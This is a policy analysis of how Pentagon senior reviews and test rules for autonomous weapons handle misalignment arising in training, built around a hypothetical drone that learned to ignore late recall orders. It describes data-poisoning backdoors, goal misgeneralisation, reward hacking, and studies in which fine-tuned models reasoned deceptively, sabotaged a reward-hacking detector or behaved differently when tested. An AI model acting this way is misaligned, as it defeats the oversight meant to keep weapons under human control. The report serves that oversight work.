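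The strategy has less political support than it once had. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum aimed at "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Its section on responsible AI is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate. An official who held up a weapon over its responsible-AI paperwork would now have to resist some political pressure.

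The new strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements that slow the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review, or perhaps only its criterion on AI principles. The review is departmental policy, so it may qualify, but the directive reserves the power to waive it for the deputy secretary.

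The principles would remain in force without the strategy, because the directive sets them out in full. The pending rewrite of the directive puts them at greater risk, since the new version has to fit the White House's four properties for AI (reliable, robust, steerable and controllable). The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the department's Governable principle. But none of the four properties requires anyone to understand how engineers developed a system. If the department replaced its five principles with these properties, officials would lose their strongest basis in the directive's text for asking about training.

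### Sabotage through the supply chain

The glossary lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure. This could happen while contractors are training a model. For example, an enemy who slipped doctored pictures into the drone's training set could teach it to ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger.

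Both reviews have a criterion on minimising failures, so an official could ask where each dataset came from, whether the contractor built on a model that another company had trained, who had access to the training computers, and how the contractor searched for backdoors. An official with a more traditional idea of a supply chain might instead accept evidence about the origin of chips and the security of suppliers' networks.

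The White House's June memorandum strengthened the case for asking about suppliers. It requires the national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would cover a supplier that quietly retrained a model after delivery, but not a tendency the model already had at delivery.

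The contractor created the drone's recall rule by accident, but evidence that reveals sabotage might also reveal accidents like this one. If the contractor kept detailed records of its training runs to guard against tampering, an official's staff could see from them that the simulator never sent a late recall.

### Failures of any cause

The best argument that the reviews already cover training-stage misalignment comes from the definition of failure. Before formal development, the officials must verify that the design "addresses and minimizes the probability and consequences of failures". A failure is any inability to perform as intended, which includes a weapon acting on an unintended goal that conflicts with its orders. The officials therefore have to consider this risk, and they could hardly do so without asking what the contractor did about it.

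The glossary's list of causes does not include learned goals, but the list is open-ended, so the omission does little to weaken this argument. A better objection is that the criterion gives the officials a responsibility but does not specify what evidence they should examine. For more familiar causes of failure, the directive cites standards that a service can show it followed, such as DoD Instruction 8500.01 for cybersecurity and Military Standard 882E for system safety. It cites no such standard for learned goals, and it does not mention inspecting training data, reward design or the internal workings of a model. An official who wanted any of these inspected would have to work out what to request and how to judge the results.

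The directive allows the officials to inquire into training but does not require it. They don't have to approve a weapon, so they could refuse until they had seen whatever training records they wanted, even if no specific wording in the directive supported the request. The wording matters more for what the services prepare without being asked and for what a busy official will approve.

The Pentagon has been more specific about other software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that develop software with AI to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires human approval of any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These rules cover AI that helps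 write software, not trained models that control weapons, and the senior review criteria contain nothing similar.

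## How training can shape a weapon's behaviour, and when it happens

The questions an official should ask about training depend on which part of the weapon the engineers trained. That part might be an image classifier that recognises targets, a control policy that flies the aircraft, or a language model that plans the mission and directs other systems. Training can give any of them an unintended disposition, but it is much less clear that all of them can have goals.

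### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each category, such as "launcher" or "lorry". Engineers train it on labelled pictures, and it comes to rely on whatever features reduce its errors, including ones the engineers never noticed. Suppose a contractor photographed nearly all its launchers just after they had driven across sand, so the pictures show deep wheel tracks. The classifier may learn to identify launchers by their tracks. It would then miss a launcher parked on tarmac, and it might give a high launcher score to a tractor in a freshly ploughed field.

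That is a disposition, and it might not show until the weapon flew over farmland. It is hardly a goal, because the classifier only scores one picture at a time. It doesn't choose what to look at or act to bring anything about. If the weapon pursues targets, other software makes it do so, and an engineer may have written that software by hand.

### Air-combat agents

A control policy turns the current situation into an action, many times a second. The best-documented military example comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Their opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager reported no major issues but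 "some differences" from the simulator results. The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. These flights were experiments, so they needed no senior review.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of training for a forerunner of the X-62A agents. This agent was Lockheed Martin's entry in the trials, a simulated contest DARPA held in 2020. It came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

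The agent could act 50 times per simulated second in fights of up to 300 seconds, or 15,000 times in a full-length fight. It damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500,

and zero at any other distance. Holding the opponent at 500 feet therefore did damage at a rate of 1, and at 1,750 feet the rate fell to a half. The simulator's reward depended only on damage dealt. A beginner almost never gets its nose onto the opponent, so this reward alone would have taught it very little. The team added "shaped" rewards for useful intermediate steps, drawing on expert knowledge of air combat. They trained three policies with different reward functions, then trained a fourth to switch between them.

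They also used a training objective that favours variety. At each step the agent earned

r + αH,

where r is the reward, H measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and α sets how much that spread counts. If two manoeuvres earn the same reward, this objective favours keeping both in use. Wherever the reward doesn't distinguish a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one, the engineers have left the choice open.

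Training in a simulator like this could produce several unwanted tendencies. The basic reward did not penalise reckless passes. No fight lasted more than five minutes, so training gave an agent little incentive to save fuel for the flight home. The simulator also supplied the opponent's exact position and remaining "health" without sensor noise, so a policy could learn to depend on information that no real aircraft would have. Designers can offset some of these problems with shaped rewards, but only the problems they think of.

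DARPA's team knew about at least one gap in an AI agent's training. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent beat a human pilot in all five simulated matches before anyone had trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Engineers can fix a gap like that before a live flight because they know about it.

It is reasonable to say that an air-combat agent learns a goal, because it manoeuvres towards a firing position wherever the opponent starts. But its inputs are quantities such as positions, speeds and angles, and none of them represents a commander's intent or whether the agent is in a test or a war.

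### Language models that plan or direct

The developer of a general-purpose language model first trains it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. The developer then trains it on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers, and uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes tests. A defence contractor might add a final round of training on military documents and planning exercises.

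Suppose staff officers graded those exercises and gave higher scores to plans they found convincing. The model could learn to write convincing plans, which would mostly be good plans. But it might also learn to leave out doubts about the intelligence, because plans with fewer doubts scored better. Officers would notice if a plan left out doubts they already knew about, so the model might learn to omit only those they were unlikely to know about.

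The word "goal" fits a language model working as an agent better than it fits a classifier or an autopilot. Such a model can keep to an objective over hundreds of steps, try another method when one fails and state the objective in words. It also has broad knowledge of how people and organisations work, including how they test software. But its apparent aims can change with the wording of its instructions, so "disposition" is often the safer term.

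### The case against talking about goals

There is a strong case that narrow components have no real goals. Engineers would say that the classifier that looks for wheel tracks has learned a spurious correlation, and that an autopilot that flies badly outside its simulator has met conditions its training did not cover. They have long addressed both faults with better data and more varied trials. Saying that the classifier "wants" tracks does not help predict its behaviour any better than the ordinary description does.

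A narrow component also has very little capacity to scheme. The recall-ignoring drone's control policy receives its position, its speed, the distance to the target and any recall signal. It has no concept of a tester, so it cannot behave well in order to pass a test. If it behaves differently in testing and in combat, some input must differ too, and testers who reproduce that input will see the fault. Describing such a component as having goals may even do harm if officials worry about treachery and nobody checks when the simulator sent its recall signals.

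This argument holds for image classifiers and largely holds for today's autopilots. But it is mostly about what to call the fault and how to fix it, and the drone that flew on towards the bus is just as dangerous if its fault is called a gap in training coverage. The argument is also weaker for a policy trained by reinforcement learning than for a classifier, because such a policy can competently pursue the wrong outcome and correct for obstacles. It does not apply to a language model that was trained on text about weapons testing and can often infer what its users are trying to find out.

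### Goal misgeneralisation

The drone's recall rule is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues the learned goal in new situations where the two require different actions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard demonstration. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as getting the coin.

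Moving the coin in as little as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. This suggests that a contractor could fix the drone by adding a few late recalls to its simulator. But the researchers had created the problem deliberately, so they knew which detail to vary. A contractor's simulator holds thousands of details constant, and its designers may not have a list of them.

That experiment used a simple game and an agent that was tiny by current standards. It shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often it would occur in a weapon.

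### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the scoring rule is wrong, and the model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. In a well-known example published in 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

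Reward hacking should be easier to notice than goal misgeneralisation, because it happens during training and anyone watching the boat can see the problem. It is harder to notice when a program scores the agent and nobody reads the results. The air-combat simulator's rules made something similar possible. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight, so an agent could win without firing by drawing its opponent below that altitude. A pilot might consider this a good tactic in a simulator but a poor one to learn for flying over real hills.

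The most famous military example of reward hacking never happened. In 2023, news outlets reported that an American drone in a simulation had killed its operator for forbidding it to attack missile sites. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force officer who had told the story at a conference in London, then said he had misspoken and it was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation.

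Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the agent has tried, so a narrow control policy would learn to attack its operator only if the simulator contained an operator it could attack and doing so raised its score. Most contractors would have no reason to build such a simulator, which weakens the thought experiment in which a weapon learns to attack its operator. A language model is different because it could infer from general knowledge that a person or a communications link stands in the way of its task. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents exceeded their authorised scope, though the causes varied and learned goals may not explain all of them.

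### Poisoned data

Backdoors like the one a saboteur might plant in the drone have worked in experiments. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that doctored training pictures could make a road-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a small sticker. The classifier still read ordinary signs well.

An attacker can change how a language model behaves by controlling a tiny share of its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest,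 so the 250 planted documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text.

Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore be able to plant a backdoor, if a developer collects those pages and its filters miss them. However, the backdoor in the experiment only made models produce gibberish, and the result does not establish that so few documents could teach a much larger model something as specific as sparing one country's vehicles. The same study found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter rounds of training that adapt a finished model, where the planted examples taught models to comply with harmful requests. A contractor's own fine-tuning data is a much smaller collection, so it is easier to check but also easier for an insider to tamper with.

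### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and poisoning cause faults related to the part of the training that went wrong. In language models, a narrow fault can also spread to unrelated behaviour.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised tyrants or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

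A control model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal. So did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment, and a plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user in this way. When the researchers added a trigger phrase to the insecure examples, the resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers unless the trigger was present.

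The researchers in that experiment chose the bad examples deliberately. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in training that rewarded bad behaviour by mistake (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success code before any test had run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to those cheats.

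The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in evaluations unrelated to cheating. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, hiding a harmful aim behind a friendly answer. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

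These rates do not apply to models in general, because the team taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks that could be exploited. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Neither experiment involved military work, but they suggest that a contractor who fine-tunes a language model against a flawed planning simulator could get a model that misbehaves in other ways as well as exploiting the simulator, and that a reviewer who checked only its conversation might miss the wider misbehaviour. Researchers have since tried to find such dispositions in models trained to hide them.

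### Where training falls between the reviews

The training that matters may take place before the two senior reviews, between them or, with later updates, after them.

| Stage | Model built for the weapon | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | The contractor may train prototypes | The developer has probably finished the main training |
| First review | Officials see a design and plans for testing | Officials could examine the model itself, if the developer allows it |
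| Formal development | The contractor trains the final model | The contractor fine-tunes the model and connects it to other software |
| Second review | Officials see test results for the final model | Officials see test results for the adapted model, and perhaps little about its original training |

For a purpose-built model, problems are easiest to prevent at the first review, before the main training run. Adding late recalls to the drone's simulator would take very little work at that stage. But problems are also hardest to find then, because officials have only plans to look at, not a final model. By the second review, officials can test a model, but correcting its training could mean repeating months or years of work.

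In the ACE programme, for example, training could take years, and teams often had to give up exploring other algorithms to stay on schedule, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). During the build-up to flight, engineers also settled what the agents could observe, which actions they could take, their task and the training method. These choices determine which dispositions an agent could pick up, and engineers may make them well before anyone prepares a file for senior officials.

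Other parts of the software changed until very late. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming of the agents. Changing code is not the same as retraining a model, and fast correction is a strength in a test programme. But if a weapon were developed this way, officials could learn little about the agent's final behaviour from the design they approved at the first review.

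The plans may also be weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, whose uses included automatic target identification. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, but early requirements shape what engineers later train a model to do. The survey did not establish that any of the projects needed senior review. The Pentagon division that helps staff understand the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

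A commercial model may exist before anyone has proposed the weapon, so officials could in principle have it examined before formal development. However, its developer chose the training data and rewards for other purposes, and the directive does not bind AI companies. The department can impose duties on a company by contract, but it cannot change how the company trained the model. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the government depends on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

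### What Anthropic said about its own model

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a rare case of a developer publicly judging its own models unfit for a military use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

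Pete Hegseth responded that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP. He then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Donald Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

The two sides were largely answering different questions. Hegseth was addressing who decides how the military uses a product it has bought, and there is a good argument that an elected government should decide, not a company. Amodei made a general technical claim about reliability, which could be true whoever has the authority. He did not say that Claude had a hidden goal, and a company defending a contract term has reasons to stress its product's limits. But Anthropic knows far more than the Pentagon about how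 it trained Claude, so its doubts deserve some weight as evidence.

The senior review would be a sensible place to examine that evidence, but none of the fourteen criteria requires officials to ask a model's developer whether the model is fit for the weapon. The White House's June memorandum may also make developers more cautious about volunteering an opinion. As the Council on Foreign Relations noted, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A company could still give a technical warning, which is not a limit on use, but it would have to trust the department to recognise the difference.

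## What the required testing measures

The officials who decide whether to field a trained weapon learn about it mostly from its test results. Section 3 of the directive sets out the required tests in one page. The requirements also apply to weapons exempt from senior review, however the department buys them. The table shows what each kind of test involves, though in practice the kinds overlap.

| Test | Who runs it | What goes in | What testers record | What counts as a pass |
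|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software verification and validation | The service's programme office and the contractor | Requirements, software and any training data | Whether the software meets each requirement, and whether the requirements suit the mission | Any AI is "robust according to design requirements" |
| Cyber testing | The service's cyber testers | The weapon, its networks and users, and simulated attackers | Weaknesses, and how well the weapon works under attack | The weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace" |
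| Developmental testing | Government test teams and the contractor | Simulations, test data and range trials | Error rates, limits and defects | The weapon meets the programme's performance requirements |
| Operational testing | The services' operational test agencies | Military users, realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts | Mission results, unexpected behaviour and users' reactions | Evaluators judge the weapon effective, suitable and survivable |

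Section 3 gives no numerical pass mark for any of these tests, so each programme has to set its own. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for test plans that stress a weapon to at least the limits of its expected mission, and sometimes beyond. A recall four seconds before impact is well within the drone's expected mission, so such a plan should include one, but its writers would first have to think of recall timing as a variable.

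### Software verification and cyber testing

A trained model has no lines of code that engineers can check against each requirement, so they mostly have to judge it from its behaviour. The wording of a requirement therefore strongly affects what they test. A requirement that the drone break off "when recalled at any moment while it can still turn away" would force testers to try a late recall, but "when recalled" alone would not. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, untestable or poorly defined, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

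The word "robust" causes a similar problem. Some engineers use it to mean that small changes in a model's input barely change its output, and others to mean that the model's worst performance is still acceptable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes both uses. The drone would do well on the first kind of test if slightly blurring its camera image never changed its decision about a recall, but it would fail the second kind if the test included a late recall.

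Cyber testers look for ways that an attacker could take over, disable or mislead the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires the cyber part of operational testing to include representative users and a realistic environment, which may extend to maintainers, network defenders and the help desk. The department has since issued a separate manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). These tests might show that an enemy could forge a recall or replace the drone's model with another. They are unlikely to show that the drone ignores genuine recalls in the last few seconds, because that fault can occur without an attacker.

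### Developmental testing

Suppose testers show the drone's recognition model 1,000 pictures, 50 of which contain a launcher. The model flags 60 pictures and is right about 45 of them. Testers would commonly report three figures:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (45 + 935) / 1,000 = 98%.
- Precision, the share of flagged pictures that contain a launcher: 45 / 60 = 75%.
- The detection rate, the share of launchers that the model found: 45 / 50 = 90%. (Engineers also call this "recall", which has nothing to do with recalling a drone.)

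Accuracy alone can mislead, since a model that never flagged anything would score 95% here. But none of the three figures depends on why the model gave its answers. If the launchers in the test pictures have fresh wheel tracks behind them, a model that looks for tracks will score as well as one that looks for launchers.

Control policies trained by reinforcement learning are harder to score. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook offers no general measure for them beyond success rate. It calls the reward function the natural measure of performance, because any better measure would also have made a better reward. That is logical, but it means testing the policy with the same function used to train it. The drone's rule about recalls earned full reward in training, so it would earn full reward again in a test with the same timing.

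Testers also can't try every combination of weather, speed, terrain and recall timing. They usually test a spread of combinations and estimate the results in between, assuming that performance changes smoothly. The guidebook warns that this assumption is often false for trained models, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are. Suppose testers recall the drone 120, 90, 60 and 30 seconds before impact, and it turns away each time. A smooth curve through those results would put the recall success rate at 100% all the way to impact.

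One remedy in the guidebook is search-based testing, in which a program uses the result of each trial to choose the next one, looking for conditions in which the model does badly. This needs an approved simulator. The search might well find the drone's fault if it could send recalls at any moment, but it would miss the fault if the testers borrowed the contractor's simulator, with its 30-second minimum.

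Under the guidebook, testers should also find out what the contractor has an incentive to maximise. In its example of an imaginary chemical-weapons detector, if the contractor's incentives depend on catching every attack, training will heavily penalise missed attacks, and the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly cautioned that technical measures of a model may not match its performance in operations, and recommended that programme offices develop the measures with testers and operators from early on.

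### Operational testing

Operational testing adds opponents who adapt by jamming, hiding or setting out decoys. The service's operational test agency runs the trials. The director of operational test and evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and for others the office has chosen to oversee.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main rules for AI. It requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the data the developers used, and that the developers never see. This dataset must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For example, if a classifier relied on wheel tracks to identify launchers, pictures of launchers parked on tarmac, where they leave no tracks, would quickly reveal the problem.

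Test agencies also have to evaluate how often a system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds, and whether its users can predict its actions and react to surprises. Some of these measures could reveal the drone's fault. If an operator sent a late recall during a trial and the drone kept attacking, the attack would count as an unintended task, and the operator would not have predicted it.

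However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI" until the test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone's recognition model but not the part that controls whether it returns when recalled. It also excludes air-combat agents like those in DARPA's programme and language models that plan missions. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, because the manual's instructions to test planners include accounting for "hallucinations", a fault of generative models.

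The directive still requires operational testing of these weapons, but the exclusion leaves testers without official procedures for the kinds of model most likely to have acquired something like a goal. The department may have been right not to issue procedures it had no confidence in. Even so, the three officials could receive a report that a weapon had passed operational testing when there was no agreed method for testing its most important component.

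The manual also notes that training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a test result applies to the model tested, not to the contractor's training method.

### Operating states and the transition matrix

Section 3 has further rules for software that changes after its first operational test. Each new or revised operating state, which the Department of Defense defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", needs extra testing, as directed by the director of operational test and evaluation. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes the possible moves between states, may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

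These terms suit software with a short list of modes. The drone might have four, and its matrix could look like this, where 1 means that the drone can move from the state on the left to the state at the top, or stay where it is:

| From | Search | Approach | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

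Testers can check all ten permitted transitions in the table and try to provoke the six forbidden ones, such as going straight from searching to attacking. An engineer who adds a fifth mode also adds a row and a column, so testers can see which new transitions to check.

A recall during an attack corresponds to the 1 in the "Attack" row under "Return". That entry is the same whether the drone has learned the right rule or the wrong one, because the drone can break off an attack in either case. The rules differ in when it does so, which the matrix doesn't show. Retraining could likewise change the drone's behaviour a great deal without adding a mode or altering an entry.

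Testers could try to list the internal states of the neural network instead. The directive's definition allows this, since a network's internal values form a vector. But even a tiny network of 100 units, each either on or off, has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Real units usually take far more than two values, and few of the states would mean anything to a tester.

Listing modes works better when hand-written software supervises the trained model. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes one such design, runtime assurance, in which a monitor constantly checks whether to trust the model and can hand control to a simpler, more dependable controller. Testers can easily list "model in control" and "backup in control" as modes. If every recall handed control to a backup that turned the drone away, the exception the drone had learned would no longer matter, though testers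 would need to confirm that the switch happened in time. But the directive doesn't require this design, and designers would still have to foresee the danger.

### What the guidance asks about training

Both the AI guidebook and the operational testing manual call for a review of training data. The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to ensure that test agencies can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test plans must describe the datasets and state when, how and how often the contractor trains the model. Testers are also supposed to help shape contracts so that they can obtain the trained parameters and details of the training method.

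This is much more specific than anything in the senior review criteria. An official who wanted training records could point to the manual and ask why the test agency didn't have them. Contractors may regard these records as valuable intellectual property and refuse to share them. The Department of Defense also acknowledges in the guidebook that testers sometimes can't even query a model separately from the weapon that contains it.

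The guidebook suggests useful questions about the data, including whether the labels are correct, whether anyone has poisoned the data, and whether the data "fully cover the intended mission space." A tester who asked the last question about the drone's simulator might notice that recalls never came late. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data during training, so there may be no fixed dataset to check. The tester would need to examine the simulator's settings instead. The guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions.

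The guidebook also says testers should look for reward hacking, and describes this as a key part of developmental testing for reinforcement learning. It recommends testing early how vulnerable a design is, but its short section on the subject doesn't specify a test. The manual's procedures don't mention reward hacking, which is unsurprising because they exclude reinforcement learning.

A tester who followed the guidebook's advice could still miss the drone's fault, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation rather than reward hacking.

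On model internals, the guidebook has a long section about finding out whether a model decides "for the right reasons", rather than getting acceptable results by coincidence. One method estimates how strongly each input affects the output. For input x_i, testers calculate

S_i = |∂f(x) / ∂x_i|,

where f(x) is the model's output. In a picture, the pixels with the largest values of S_i are the ones to which the answer is most sensitive. If those pixels lay on the ground behind the launcher, testers would have good reason to suspect that the classifier was using wheel tracks. The method is less helpful for the drone because it examines one situation at a time. The recall signal would have a large effect with a minute to go and almost none with four seconds to go, so the result would depend on which situation the testers chose.

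Mathematical proof could do better for a small control policy. Formal methods, which the guidebook also covers, can sometimes prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a range, not just for the inputs that testers tried. Engineers could write the drone's rule as

recall received and t ≥ t_min ⇒ break off,

where t is the time to impact and t_min is the least time the drone needs to turn away. No proof could succeed for the drone with the wrong rule, and some tools would produce a late recall as a counterexample. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. This is far smaller than a large language model, but a control policy for a drone might be small enough. The main difficulty would be thinking of every rule worth proving.

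The manual calls for test agencies to evaluate how well humans can interpret a model's decisions. But the stated reason for obtaining the model's trained parameters is to evaluate the developer's performance results. Testers could also use the parameters to look for unintended goals, though the manual doesn't require this.

Neither document's test procedures help much with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. The guidebook recommends adversarial searches for failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". Searching for those failures doesn't change them, but a capable language model might change its behaviour if it detected that it was being tested. The manual has no procedure for finding behaviour that a model hides.

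The manual comes closest to requiring a test for misalignment from training where it requires live fire testing to include data poisoning. Live fire testing examines how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. The manual doesn't specify whether testers should poison a copy of the training data to see how the model responds or search the finished model for a backdoor. Only the search could reveal a backdoor that someone had already planted.

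The documents may not adequately cover language models that recommend targets. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and the operational manual excludes generative AI. The AI guidebook does cover language models, but it describes generative AI testing as being in its infancy.

### The capacity to test

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a study of how the Air Force tests AI. It found that the Air Force lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of the problem. The department has far more written guidance now because the manual and both guidebooks came out after the study. But according to the AI guidebook, as of February 2025 the department had published no procedures for validating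 machine-learning models, even though department policy requires such validation.

The office that issued the manual then lost about half its staff. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. His memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

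The order left in place the services' own test agencies, which run the operational trials. If the office was duplicating their work, the cuts might do little harm. But the office is valuable partly because it doesn't belong to the service that wants the weapon. It also has to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI, now with fewer people.

The Pentagon wants to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is supposed to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review, the project will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding". In a memo the next day, the Army called for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and other fire support, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028.

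The project may also change who does the testing. The National Law Review predicts that the Pentagon's unmanned systems office will handle both technology development and developmental testing, and that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it would also put the people who judge a weapon under pressure to deliver it. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would go further and give a new robotics command its own operational test authority.

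The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk. They also promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing, and the milestones in their memo of 30 November, as Vincent reported them, include no date for it.

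Exercises with real units may well reveal faults that a contractor's simulator would miss, and a military user is more likely than an engineer to send a recall at an awkward moment. But their value depends heavily on how the organisers score them. A competition that counted only targets destroyed would slightly favour a drone that ignored late recalls, because it would finish strikes that a drone that obeyed them would abandon. Combat performance would be the most realistic evidence, but for a weapon that needs senior review, it would normally arrive only after officials had approved fielding.

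## What a passed test shows about a system's goals

A test agency could reply that it doesn't need to know what a trained weapon has learned. The directive calls for tests under realistic conditions. If testers choose their trials fairly from the situations troops will meet, a bad disposition will cause bad behaviour about as often in tests as in combat. A drone that ignores one recall in 20 in combat will ignore about one in 20 on the range, whether the cause is a coding error, a weak radio or a rule it learned in a simulator. Officials then only have to compare the failure rate with the rate they will accept.

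Regulators reason similarly about medicines. They can approve a drug when trials show that it works, sometimes before anyone knows how. A count of failures also includes those with causes nobody anticipated, whereas an engineer's explanation of why a model behaved well could be wrong.

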